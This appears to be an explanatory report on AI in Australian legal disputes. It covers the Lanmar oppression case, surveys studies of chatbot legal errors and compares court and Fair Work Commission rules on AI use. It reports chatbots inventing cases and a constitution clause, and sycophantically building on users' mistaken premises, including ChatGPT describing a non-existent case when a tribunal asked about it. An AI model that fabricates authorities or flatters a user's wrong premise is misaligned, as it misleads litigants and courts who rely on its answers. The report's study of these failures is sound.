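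The dispute began in early 2025, while Lanmar was preparing a tender for a large Defence project called Naval Asset Management System Support. Mr Drebber and Mr O'Connor were unhappy with Mr Landes's contribution. In text messages that Cole and Cooper quote, they agreed that he "needs to go" and called him "a complete dud", and they then consulted ChatGPT.

### The "HR problem resolution" document

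ChatGPT generated a document titled "HR problem resolution", which prescribed a "START" framework "plainly directed to employee relations and not corporate governance". According to *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, the document also included a performance management plan, which employers use to set targets for a struggling worker and record whether the worker meets them.

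An employee who loses a job may have a claim for unpaid entitlements or unlawful dismissal, but normally has no money tied up in the business. Mr Landes was an owner, so if his colleagues took away his role and income, his capital would stay in a company they controlled.

The document's final step was to remove Mr Landes from daily management and make him "more of a passive shareholder in the business". So the plan included his shareholding, but the published accounts mention no step for buying his shares. That final step comes close to describing oppression of an owner who had expected to help run the company.

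Other suggestions could have led the two men to breach their own duties as directors. One was to divert business opportunities from Lanmar to companies that did not include Mr Landes. Directors must act in good faith in the interests of their company and must not use their position to benefit themselves at its expense. In *Cook v Deeks* (1916), a Canadian case, three of a construction company's four owners took a railway contract in their own names to cut out the fourth, and the Privy Council held that the benefit of the contract belonged to the company. Cole and Cooper do not list any such diversion among the things Mr Drebber and Mr O'Connor actually did.

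ChatGPT also cited a clause of the company's constitution that did not exist, according to Neely, who relies on a summary by the law firm Clayton Utz. This was probably the less harmful mistake, since a director can check a clause by opening the constitution. The employment framing was harder to recognise as a mistake because nothing in it was obviously false, and performance plans are a sensible tool that many managers have used.

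The published accounts do not reproduce the two directors' questions, so it is unclear whether they or ChatGPT first treated the matter as a staffing problem. The directors may have described it that way, and language models' answers often build on a user's mistaken premise. Justice Black criticised both the answer and the decision to rely on it, writing that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law and that the directors' research "did not extend to taking legal advice".

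### What the two directors did

Over the following months Mr Drebber and Mr O'Connor took away most of Mr Landes's part in running the business. Mr O'Connor demanded that Mr Landes hand over Xero, the software Lanmar used for its accounts and payroll. Mr Drebber demanded that he give up the rest of his financial responsibilities and told the company's bankers not to speak to him.

They also kept him away from clients and staff. Mr O'Connor told him not to go ahead with a presentation to a potential client. Mr Drebber excluded him from the naval tender because, he said, the discussions concerned services into which he was not "operationally integrated". Their removal of his responsibilities made this increasingly true. The two men hired people without involving him and met to discuss Lanmar's growth without his knowledge.

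At one meeting they presented Mr Landes with the plan and told him that the majority had no confidence in him. He replied in a written statement that he was a director, not a member of staff. He had identified the main legal error in the plan, and they did not need a lawyer to understand it, but they carried on.

In May 2025 the other two directors outvoted Mr Landes on resolutions to defer dividends and bonuses, assess the directors' responsibilities and introduce incentives. Justice Black concluded that the resolutions were designed to reduce Mr Landes's remuneration, which the two men denied. The judge also thought that Mr O'Connor might have used ChatGPT to draft one of them, because its wording was generic and it referred to a director as "he or she" when all three were men. This is weak evidence, since lawyers' templates often use the same phrase, but the resolution would have had the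 same effect whoever wrote it.

### What counts as oppression

Section 232 of the Corporations Act allows a court to step in when the conduct of a company's affairs is oppressive to, unfairly prejudicial to or unfairly discriminatory against a shareholder, or contrary to the interests of the shareholders as a whole. A single act, a failure to act or a resolution can be enough. Judges consider whether the conduct was commercially unfair by ordinary standards of reasonableness and fair dealing, and do not usually spend long on the differences between the statutory phrases.

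A shareholder who claims oppression does not have to prove that anybody broke the law. Piesiewicz and Rallings (2026) point out in *Oppression is not unlawfulness*, a note on a Federal Court case that their client won, that oppression is separate from breach of a director's duty. The distinction matters in a company like Lanmar, where two owners can outvote a third, because a majority can use a valid power unfairly. Two-thirds of the votes would normally have been enough even to remove Mr Landes as a director, unless the company's constitution said otherwise.

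Excluding an owner from management is not always oppressive, because a court will not make business partners who have fallen out keep working together. Justice Black said that exclusion may be oppressive when the majority also fails to make a reasonable offer for the excluded owner's shares. The House of Lords had given the reasoning in *O'Neill v Phillips* (1999), an English case that Australian courts often cite. If the majority offers a fair price, the excluded owner can sell and leave, and has little to complain about. Without an offer, the majority keeps control of the company and of the excluded owner's capital.

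Disputes like this are fairly common. *WIJOAV Services Pty Ltd v Goldstone Private Equity Pty Ltd* (Justice Jackman, 2025) concerned an oppression claim between two directors who each owned half of two companies. One had terminated the other's employment and then used four resolutions to exclude the other from management. The conduct in *Liu v Miller-Kovacs, in the matter of Privato Enterprises Pty Limited* (Justice Halley, 2025) was more blatant. The defendants lodged a document in the plaintiffs' names to alter the official companies register, and the plaintiffs stopped being shareholders.

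Justice Black found two kinds of oppression at Lanmar. The first was excluding Mr Landes and his holding company from management from February 2025 onwards without giving them a chance to withdraw their capital on reasonable terms. The judge accepted that Mr Drebber and Mr O'Connor probably believed Mr Landes was underperforming. But the test is whether the conduct was fair, not whether the people responsible were sincere, and they would have owed him a fair way out even if they were right about his work.

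The second was the change in dividends. Mr Drebber and Mr O'Connor argued that Lanmar needed to keep its cash because of the naval contract. That is an ordinary reason to defer a dividend, and a court would usually leave the decision to the directors. But the owners had previously understood that the company would pay dividends, and the judge found that the failure to pay was "directed to removing income" from the shareholders.

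Paying no dividends could be unfair to one owner, even though the other two also went without, because it probably affected him more. A director who has lost his responsibilities has little prospect of earning an incentive payment, so dividends matter more to him than to colleagues who still run the firm. The majority can also wait more easily, because they can vote to resume dividends whenever they like.

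### The offers to buy his shares

Mr Landes had offered to sell his share to the other two for $8.1 million, a price based on six times Lanmar's earnings for the 2025 financial year, but they refused. If that price was a third of the company's value, he valued Lanmar at $24.3 million, which implies earnings of about $4 million that year.

The refusal was weak evidence against them, because $8.1 million might have been too high. Six times earnings is a reasonable price only if the earnings are likely to last, and Lanmar depended heavily on one government department.

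Between December 2025 and March 2026, the defendants made their own offers. These required Mr Landes to resign as a director and his holding company to transfer its shares immediately, with payment only in instalments over a long period. Justice Black held that these terms were not reasonable and did not cure the oppression.

He was concerned about what could happen to the later instalments over at least 18 months. The buyers might run out of money, the company might perform badly, the people in control might manipulate its earnings, or the scope of its contracts might change. Mr Landes would have carried all these risks after giving up his shares and his place on the board, so he could have done little to protect himself and might not have known something was going wrong.

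Paying by instalments is a normal way to buy a business when the buyers lack cash, and is not unfair in itself. The defendants might have done better if they had paid a large part at the start, or let Mr Landes keep some of the shares as security until they had paid for them.

The judge did not find that the offers were too low, because neither side had proved what the shares were worth. Without that value, WLLHLL Holdings, as the plaintiff, could not show that a price was unreasonable. Owners who exclude a colleague therefore need to think about the timing and security of payment as well as the amount.

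### Why all three owners had to sell

Section 233 lets a court make any order it considers appropriate once it has found oppression. Applicants usually ask for a buy-out, and WLLHLL Holdings asked the court to order the other two shareholders to buy its shares. In another oppression case, the Federal Court of Australia instead ordered the company itself to buy the oppressed owner's shares and reduce its share capital to match.

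Justice Black could not order a buy-out because he had no reliable price. He rejected the opinions of both sides' expert valuers because their reports relied on unclear financial forecasts and did not deal properly with the risk of Lanmar's reliance on the naval contract. A valuer who assumes that such a contract will run smoothly for years will reach a very different figure from one who allows for delays or cancellation. Choosing a figure between the two valuations would not have solved the problem, because both were unreliable.

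The defendants also argued that they could not afford to buy Mr Landes out. The judge said this would not have decided the matter if he had otherwise been ready to order a purchase.

Instead he appointed a receiver to sell all the shares together on the open market. No expert needs to value them, because the price is whatever a buyer will pay. A joint sale also helps Mr Landes, whose third would probably fetch a poor price on its own because the buyer would be a minority owner too. A buyer of every share gets full control and should pay more for it, and each of the three should presumably receive a third of the proceeds.

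The receiver's job covered only the shares. Lanmar kept its contracts and staff, and the existing managers continued to run it. If anyone failed to cooperate with the sale, the court could appoint a receiver and manager over the whole business.

The alternative was to wind Lanmar up, which means closing the company, selling what it owns, paying its debts and distributing the rest. A court can order this where it is "just and equitable". Justice Black said that, because the relationship between the owners had failed, he would have wound Lanmar up if he had not appointed the receiver. He preferred not to close a profitable company with about 40 employees.

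Mr Landes won the case and a way to leave the company, but he did not get the buy-out he wanted or any assurance of $8.1 million. Mr Drebber and Mr O'Connor had tried to remove one owner from the company, but the court ordered the sale of their own shares as well.

There is no sign of an appeal. A party in NSW normally has 28 days to appeal, or three months if it gives timely notice that it intends to appeal. Neely's article, published on 27 November, more than four months after the judgment, treats the decision as standing. This is only modest evidence that nobody appealed, because a short article about AI in boardrooms might not have mentioned it.

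### Did ChatGPT cause the dispute?

Mr Drebber and Mr O'Connor had fallen out with Mr Landes over his work, and had agreed by text message that he should go, before ChatGPT produced anything. Cole and Cooper's claim that treating him as an employee was "the ultimate catalyst for the entire dispute" therefore seems too strong. Lawyerly, a legal news service, reports more carefully that Mr Drebber and Mr O'Connor relied on ChatGPT's advice "in part".

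ChatGPT probably had more influence on how they went about it. Its plan ended with Mr Landes as a passive shareholder, and they moved him towards that position by taking away his responsibilities one by one. They apparently never tried to vote him off the board, since their offers in 2025 and 2026 still required him to resign from it. The plan's orderly framework and businesslike title may also have made it easier for them to see forcing out a co-owner as routine management. But other steps, such as telling the bankers not to speak to him, are the sort of thing people in a business feud think of without help.

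The more serious effect may have been that the defendants did not see a lawyer. A competent lawyer would have asked early on who owned the shares, then told them to make Mr Landes a reasonable offer. Cole and Cooper argue that such an offer might have cured the oppression and even won them the case. Both work for a law firm that sells this kind of advice, but their argument is consistent with what Justice Black said about exclusion.

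It is less certain that the two men would have listened. They ignored Mr Landes when he told them he was not staff. They were probably in litigation and had lawyers by the time they made their own offers, which still fell short. They may also have avoided lawyers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, such as the cost or a suspicion that they would not like the answer.

The judge did not treat the use of AI as a wrong in itself. Neely compares the case with *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Federal Court judgment about the directors of the casino company Star Entertainment. The court had no objection to directors using AI to get through their board papers, which it accepted was common, but it objected to them relying privately on computer-generated summaries without any agreed policy.

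Neely concludes that the danger to directors is the record they leave, because the Lanmar plan had passed between private accounts. He recommends minutes that separate the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. This is sensible advice for a large board, but it would not have saved Mr Drebber and Mr O'Connor, because excluding a co-owner without a fair offer is unfair however well the minutes are kept. The plan and the text messages made their intentions easier to prove, but Mr Landes could have shown most of the exclusion without them, from the two men's demands of him, the instruction to the bankers and the votes in May.

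## Why do chatbots produce legal documents that fail in court?

Chatbots' legal work tends to fail in one of four ways. A chatbot may invent an authority or a document, as apparently happened in *Nikolaou* and *Ba*. It may agree with a user who is wrong, the "sycophantic tendency" that worried Judge Symons. It may apply the wrong body of law, as ChatGPT did for the Lanmar directors. Or it may miss a threshold question, which can end a case before anybody considers its merits. Branden Deysel used ChatGPT to bring a claim about two and a half years after he left his job, and lost because the time limit had passed.

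These cases illustrate the faults but do not show how common they are, partly because courts rarely notice a chatbot's good work. They also provide little evidence about the models of late 2026, because the published reports do not identify the tool used for the documents in *Ba* or *Nikolaou*, and the Lanmar advice dates from early 2025. Experiments are a better guide to error rates, although none of those described below tested Australian law.

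### How a model invents a case

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. To write, the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Justice Needham's Federal Court of Australia paper quotes Justice Perry, who describes such a model as "devoid of understanding or concepts of accuracy".

Citations are easy to imitate because they follow a strict format. An Australian citation normally has the parties' names, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number. A model writing about dismissal can produce a surname, a company name, "2024", "FWC" for the Fair Work Commission and a four-digit number, because thousands of real citations look like that. Each piece is plausible given the ones before it, but nothing checks whether the Commission ever issued that decision.

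When a chatbot writes about a famous case, the most likely continuation is usually correct because the training text repeats it so often. The correct details of an obscure case have a much smaller advantage over similar-looking alternatives. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that several older models had mentioned in their exam answers, and found that 66.9% of the precedents were false, against 14.8% of the laws. This fits the explanation, since a country has far fewer statutes than judgments, and lawyers cite the main statutes constantly.

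Invented cases can look impressive. In *Dias v Angle Auto Finance*, an unfair dismissal case that Hearsay describes, the applicant cited what appeared to be decisions of the Commission and of a Full Court of the Federal Court. In *May v Costaras* (2025), heard by the NSW Court of Appeal, an unrepresented litigant relied on a hallucinated case and used AI to script oral argument, which the court found misconceived or irrelevant.

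A model can invent a document in the same way. Policies and schedules are typical evidence in employment cases, which may be why Mr Ba's list included them.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), an American experiment, measured how often models invent citations. The researchers gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but it was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

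A 6.57% rate of false citations understates the risk to a document, because one false citation can be enough to discredit it. If each citation independently carried that risk, a document with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one false one. At a 1.23% rate, the chance would be about 12%. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the true figures lower. However, the study's count excluded real cases cited for something they never decided, and newer models in the study put more citations in each document.

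Some much higher figures still circulate. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) mentions a 2024 study in which models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of questions about American federal cases. Those figures are now out of date, and the study tested how models answered questions about cases rather than how they drafted documents.

### What a legal database changes

Many legal research tools add a step called retrieval. The tool searches a database for relevant judgments and statutes and passes extracts to the model, which writes its answer from them. The model no longer has to reconstruct a citation from patterns in its training, and the user can usually open the source.

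Retrieval makes errors less frequent but does not eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier preregistered evaluation in which commercial retrieval tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some of their sellers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. Those products have probably improved since, but in October 2026 an American federal court was still dealing with someone who had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

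The search may find the wrong case, or the model may misstate the right one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should ask not only whether a source exists but also whether it supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and in the relevant court. Dissenting judgments and repealed sections of Acts are real sources, but they do not state the current law. A quick search for the citation does not reveal errors of this kind, or false quotations like those in *Oberoi v Douglas*.

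Models also rely too readily on the documents a search returns. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. The models received the relevant documents, and then versions with subtle changes, such as a different start date for a law. They often relied on the misleading text even though their instructions allowed them to discount it, and the larger models did so more often than the smaller ones.

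The test was artificial, since the researchers designed the changes to mislead. But an out-of-date database could mislead a model in much the same way. Justice Needham similarly says that the closed systems sold to lawyers are only as good as the material in them.

Chatbots can also argue badly even with good sources. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4.1 with retrieval scored up to 88.4% on the test questions in a qualifying exam for a Polish appeal body. On the written judgment, the models' average accuracy on the substance was below 40%. The examiners worried that the models' "deceptive fluency" could fool inexperienced lawyers.

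### Asking the chatbot to check its own answer

A user may ask the chatbot whether a case it cited is real. Unless the chatbot runs a search, the answer comes from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. In ordinary writing, questions about a named case are usually followed by a description of it, and seldom by a denial that it exists, so the model is likely to give a description even if the case is invented.

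In *LJY v Occupational Therapy Board of Australia* (2025), the applicant cited a non-existent case to a Queensland tribunal, using a reference that belonged to a different case. The tribunal asked ChatGPT for an overview of the non-existent case. According to Justice Needham, ChatGPT produced one, along with a reference for finding the case and a statement that the case supported the applicant's request for a stay (an order putting a decision on hold).

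Questions that contain a mistake carry the same risk. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tests models with questions such as whether Article 20 governs the reporting of data breaches, when that article concerns data portability. A model that agrees confirms the user's error. Someone who asks "This case supports me, doesn't it?" risks the same response.

A checker that can search does considerably better but is far from perfect. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contained errors. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors, and search had improved its detection rate by 26.2%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. Together with the detection rate, this implies that about six in ten warnings were false alarms. It also caught only 52.8% of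 incorrect page references.

A gap in a database of cases can make a real case look invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same model answers against different collections of cases and found that the reported hallucination rate depended on how complete the collection was. A failed search is therefore a reason to look elsewhere before concluding that a chatbot invented the case. A person can look up most Australian judgments on AustLII, a free legal database. Finding the judgment proves that it exists, but the person still has to read it to see whether it helps.

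### How agreement becomes a legal argument

Sycophancy comes partly from a later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them or seem helpful, so this stage can reward agreement over accuracy.

When a chatbot gives legal advice, its agreement with the client may be hard to see. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that start by accepting a client's version of events, then use real legal knowledge to build a case for it. The result looks professional, and every rule it mentions may be genuine.

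Researchers tested this with 461 cases from Chinese and American courts. Each of 26 models interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. The client's answers were based on what a party had believed or alleged in the real case, while the scorers also had the court's findings. GPT-5.5, the best model, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning but 0.934 for making only claims that the interview supported. A memo can therefore report a client's account faithfully and still get the case wrong.

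In the starkest example, a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the relevant facts and made no unsupported claims, but scored zero on the legal issues. It based its analysis on the client's belief that the employer had underpaid wages, when it should first have tested whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus.

The models did worst with clients who deferred to them or said very little. Clients who challenged them got results much closer to those of cooperative clients. This is a problem for people who turn to a chatbot because they feel lost, but it suggests that users lose little by challenging its answers.

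### The wrong body of law

A model also classifies a legal problem by the user's wording. Suppose a company director types, "How do I manage out an underperforming colleague?" without mentioning that the colleague owns a third of the company. People mostly use "manage out" about staff, so the model will probably treat the colleague as an employee whom the company can discipline and who stands to lose only his job. It might then suggest written targets, regular meetings, a warning and eventually dismissal.

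Asking "Does he own any of the company?" would have exposed the error. If the answer is yes, the problem is largely one of company law, and the director needs to consider a fair offer for the colleague's shares before excluding him. A vaguer question, such as what the colleague does, might not have worked, because the director could truthfully reply "He runs finance" without correcting the assumption. Asking whether the colleague had already received a warning would have made matters worse, because it treats him as an employee.

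The example is hypothetical, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in *LexPilot*. They asked 16 students to read about real Chinese civil disputes and then describe them from memory, as if seeking advice. Law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered most to the outcome, while the other students included 68.1%.

The researchers then gave the incomplete descriptions to three models, including GPT-5.4. Only 4.2% to 7.3% of the models' answers included a warning that information was missing, while 34.4% to 41.3% still included a prediction of the result. Roughly three in ten were better because they gave general advice and explained how the missing facts would change it.

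Newer models did not solve the problem. In the main experiment, which used 432 cases, the researchers scored predictions on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the court. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 when it worked from an incomplete description. Its score rose to 0.557 after questions that brought out the missing facts, but fell to 0.386, lower than with no questions, after questions that did not. Even when the researchers required it to ask for more information and gave it two attempts, it asked no useful questions in about a quarter of the consultations.

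In Lanmar, unlike in the hypothetical example, the directors had probably mentioned Mr Landes's shares, because ChatGPT's plan ended with him as a "passive shareholder". ChatGPT still "wrongly approached the question as one of employment law", in Justice Black's words. Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake in the performance-pay dispute, following the wrong legal route despite having nearly all the facts. Supplying the missing fact helps, but the model must also detect that the fact changes the kind of case.

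The same thing can happen with countries. An Australian who asks about "wrongful termination" without saying where they live may get American law, because so much English-language legal writing is American. Models can answer many questions about smaller legal systems correctly when the question names the system. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of 305 multiple-choice questions correctly. It scored only 0.447 out of 1 for correctness on written answers, although the scoring was automatic and may have penalised some answers for their wording. People with a legal problem need something closer to the written answers, because they don't have a set of options to choose from.

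### The missed time limit

Mr Deysel resigned from Electra Lift Co. in writing on 19 October 2022. About two and a half years later, he asked the Fair Work Commission to deal with a general protections dispute over his alleged dismissal. Workers have 21 days to apply, and the Commission can allow more time only in exceptional circumstances. In *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), Deputy President Slevin put the delay at 919 days and refused to extend time, without needing to hear from the company.

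Mr Deysel had prepared his application with ChatGPT and included an extract from its advice. The advice was that the company had breached various employment and other obligations, and it suggested several legal actions, including this one. The Deputy President could "see no basis for this advice". The application also did not address what Mr Deysel would have to prove. A second threshold problem was that he had resigned, and a resignation counts as a dismissal only in limited circumstances.

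The decision does not record whether ChatGPT mentioned the 21-day limit or whether Mr Deysel told it when he had resigned, so he may have overlooked a warning. He did ignore good advice to consult a lawyer or a union representative.

If ChatGPT did leave out the time limit, it was probably because a question about whether an employer broke the law tends to produce an answer about the employer's conduct. The limit depends on a date, and the model is less likely to mention it when the prompt doesn't include one. A lawyer would normally ask "When did you leave?" early in the first meeting, because a missed deadline can defeat a claim regardless of what the employer did.

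Lou and Shin argue that most tests of legal AI miss this part of a lawyer's work. In these tests, an expert has already removed the irrelevant facts from the questions, whereas people without lawyers have to decide for themselves what matters. Lou and Shin cite research in which models silently filled in missing information 41.1% of the time, and a finding that training models to reason better made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they could not properly answer. Improvements in legal reasoning may therefore be less useful to someone like Mr Deysel than to a lawyer who knows which facts to supply.

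Their own experiment supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. They added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 law exam questions, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. Larger and newer models might be less affected, but the irrelevant details that real users include are harder to ignore than a description of a landscape.

Mr Deysel said that he had not known his rights and had feared retribution from the company. The Commission does not accept ignorance of the time limit as an excuse, and he had no evidence to support his fear of retribution. The Deputy President found that the long delay and the reliance on ChatGPT to bring an apparently unmeritorious claim were exceptional circumstances, but he held that they counted against an extension.

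Michael Byrnes, an employment lawyer writing on Mondaq, thinks the application would have failed with or without ChatGPT, but that its advice may have prompted or emboldened Mr Deysel to file. This seems right. The time limit had expired long before, so ChatGPT did not make him lose a good claim, but it may have led him, the company and the Commission to spend time on a hopeless one.

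## What must a person who uses AI in an Australian case do?

The courts in this report and the Fair Work Commission all let people use generative AI to prepare a case, but users must check what it produces, make sure evidence comes from the witness rather than the software, and keep certain information out of public chatbots. The rules differ most on whether people must say they used AI and how much it may help with a witness's statement.

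### Which rules apply

A person's obligations depend on which court or tribunal is hearing the case, and a case can move between them. A claim like Mr Ba's starts in the Fair Work Commission, may continue in Division 2 of the FCFCOA and can reach the Federal Court on appeal. Each has its own rules on AI, so a worker may have to disclose using a chatbot in the Commission but not in Division 2.

The NSW rules are the oldest of those now in force in these courts and the Commission. The NSW Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23 took effect on 3 February 2025, and the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts and reproduces it. The others appeared in 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) dates from 16 April. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued Practice Note SC Gen 25 on 14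 May to replace its guidelines of May 2024, and the FCFCOA's practice direction came out on 29 May. The Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) announced a guidance note that has applied since 20 October.

The NSW rules may change soon. Chief Justice Bell (2025), in *Use of Generative AI*, opened a review of SC Gen 23 in November 2025 and asked lawyers for submissions by 18 December. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession still marked the note "currently under review" on 9 June 2026 in its list of court guidance, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and there has been no sign of a replacement since. Any new version will also apply in the courts that have adopted the note including any later amendments, such as the District Court and the Local Court of New South Wales.

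Queensland, Western Australia and South Australia have their own guidance. In late 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal government decisions, adopted a practice direction on generative AI (Carolino, 2026, *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings*), and Tasmania's Supreme Court released guidelines (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use*).

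Practice notes do not have the force of law, but courts can consider them when they manage cases and decide who pays costs, according to *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*, a chapter of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's October 2025 report on AI in the state's courts. NSW has put parts of its note into its court rules (Supreme Court of New South Wales, 2025). In another chapter of its report, *Is legislative reform necessary for safe use of AI*, the Victorian commission proposed no new legislation for now because the people it consulted had not identified clear gaps in the existing law.

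### The five sets of rules compared

| | When must users disclose AI use? | What must they check, and how? | May AI touch affidavits and expert reports? | What must they keep out of a public tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Australia | For certain evidence, and whenever the court asks | Facts, cases, evidence, chronologies and lists of documents | Yes, with care and often with disclosure; an expert's opinion must be the expert's own | Privileged, suppressed, confidential or private material; documents from the other side that carry a duty of limited use |
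| Supreme Court of Victoria | When the court asks | Facts, cases, laws and quotations; another AI tool's confirmation does not count | Yes, with particular caution; evidence must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words, and experts must follow their code | Confidential or sensitive information |
| Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia | When someone asks, but experts must disclose | Facts, cases, laws and quotations; not with AI alone | Yes, with caution; affidavits must be in the witness's own words | Confidential or sensitive information; suppressed, subpoenaed or compulsorily disclosed material |
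| NSW Supreme Court, as adopted by the District Court of New South Wales | Affidavits must say that AI did not generate them; AI-assisted submissions must say that the author has checked the references | Citations and references to evidence; not with AI alone | Not for the content of affidavits; experts need the court's permission | Suppressed, subpoenaed or compulsorily disclosed material |
| Fair Work Commission | Always, except for spelling, grammar and formatting | Facts, cases, laws and quotations; a person must do it | It may transcribe, translate or edit a witness's words but not create the facts; expert reports fall under the general rules | Personal information about others in the case; confidential information |

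### Telling the court

The Federal Court does not generally require people to disclose that they used AI to prepare a pleading or a submission. They must disclose it if AI summarised or analysed information that a witness relies on, created images or recordings for the court, or was used in any other way that might reasonably affect whether the court admits evidence or how it uses that evidence. The disclosure goes at the start of the document and must say concisely where and how the author used AI.

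In the FCFCOA, most people do not have to disclose that they used AI unless someone asks. If asked, they should be able to say whether they used AI, which tool they used, how they checked its output and how they followed the direction. Expert witnesses must disclose their use without being asked, but the direction mentions this duty only briefly and does not specify what they must disclose.

Victoria has moved away from routine disclosure. Its 2024 guidelines encouraged people without lawyers to name the AI tool they had used, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The new practice note drops that encouragement but requires users to be ready to identify which parts of a document AI produced. This could be difficult for someone who has merged several chatbot drafts with their own writing, so it makes sense to keep the drafts.

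The Commission requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document to disclose that use. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026), a law firm's summary of the final note, lists legal research, organising facts, transcription and translation among the uses that must be disclosed. A worker who writes every word of a submission but uses ChatGPT to find the cases must therefore still disclose that.

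The Fair Work Commission's final guidance note is stricter than the draft. Under the exposure draft from March, *Guidance Note* (2026), a party could comply by writing "GenAI was used in preparing this document." Now the party must also explain how it was used. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026), the Commission has also changed its forms so that people bringing or answering claims about their individual rights must complete a section on AI, whether or not they used it. This should help people who have never heard of the guidance note.

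### Checking what the chatbot wrote

All five sets of rules call for users to confirm that the cases they cite exist and are relevant or support the point. Four of them address using AI to do this checking. The Supreme Court of Victoria is the bluntest, ruling out the use of one AI tool to confirm what another has produced. The Commission likewise wants a person to do the checking. NSW and the FCFCOA object only to relying on AI alone, and the NSW court added the word "solely" to its rule in January 2025 to make this clear.

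The Federal Court warns that a chatbot may confirm false information when asked about it, as ChatGPT did when the Queensland tribunal asked it in *LJY*. The court does not mention AI checkers.

These rules may differ less in practice than they seem to. Every court would be satisfied if a person asked a second chatbot to look for problems and then read the cases. The chatbot's check alone would not be enough for any of them, which is sensible because AI checkers still miss some errors. Victoria also lets people read the original source inside an AI product, so a lawyer whose research tool displays the full judgment doesn't need to find it elsewhere.

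Users need to check more than whether the cited material exists. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia tells them to assess first whether the output suits their case, and then to make sure it is current and concise. It also warns them not to assume that a tool is accurate because they pay for it. The Federal Court expects the person responsible for a document to have confirmed that any evidence cited in a submission exists and that lists of documents comply with the Court's rules. A list like Mr Ba's would not have met that expectation.

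The Commission and the NSW court want the check recorded in the document. In NSW, the author of an AI-assisted submission must state in it that its citations and references to evidence exist, are accurate and are relevant. Because only AI-assisted submissions need this statement, including it also reveals that the author used AI. In the Commission, lawyers, paid agents, union officials and other professional representatives must add a hyperlink to every case they cite. The Commission also recommends links for people without lawyers, who may discover that a case does not exist when they cannot find a page to link to.

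To protect confidential information, the FCFCOA requires users to turn off a chatbot's chat history and web search where they can. This could make checking harder. A chatbot that cannot search is more likely to invent a case, and a user without a history may struggle to explain later what they did. The court probably had people with sensitive documents in mind, but the instruction isn't limited to them. Users could save a copy of the conversation on their own computer and look up the law on AustLII.

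### Evidence from witnesses and experts

An affidavit is a written statement that a witness swears or affirms is true. Courts want it in the witness's own words because a judge may have to decide whether to believe the witness, and the other side may question them about it.

In NSW, people must not use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit or witness statement, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence. Each document must state that AI did not generate its content, even if the witness has never used AI. "Merely preparatory" work is allowed. A person could probably use a chatbot to turn emails into a list of dates for the witness to consider, but must not use it to write the paragraphs.

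The definition of generative AI narrows the NSW rule by excluding tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe speech or translate. A witness can therefore dictate a statement to a phone. The definition also excludes ordinary web searches, but not search engines that give an "apparently personalised textual answer", so the AI-written summary above a list of search results may count as generative AI.

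The rules differ widely on translation. The NSW practice note does not cover it, while the Commission allows AI translation if the user discloses and checks it. The FCFCOA tells people to use a translator or interpreter certified by NAATI, Australia's accreditation body for translators, for court material in another language. Certified translation costs money, but an error in a translated affidavit can change the evidence, and a witness who needs the translation would find it hard to notice the error.

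The Commission's final note makes a finer distinction than the NSW court. According to Elachi and colleagues, AI must not create the factual content of a witness statement, but it can help to create, edit or prepare the statement if the witness makes sure that it reflects their own knowledge and words. The draft had only recommended against AI-created content. It may be hard to tell helping with a statement from creating its factual content. In *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?*, McNamara (2026) found that workplace lawyers generally praised the note but wondered how it would work in practice.

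The NSW rules are strictest for expert reports. An expert must get the court's permission before using AI to draft any part of a report. The application must name the program and its version, explain the benefit of using it and identify any documents the expert proposes to put into the program. An expert who gets permission must disclose which parts used AI and normally attach a record of the prompts. The note gives examples of when seeking permission may be worthwhile, such as to use software that analyses sound recordings or very large sets of data.

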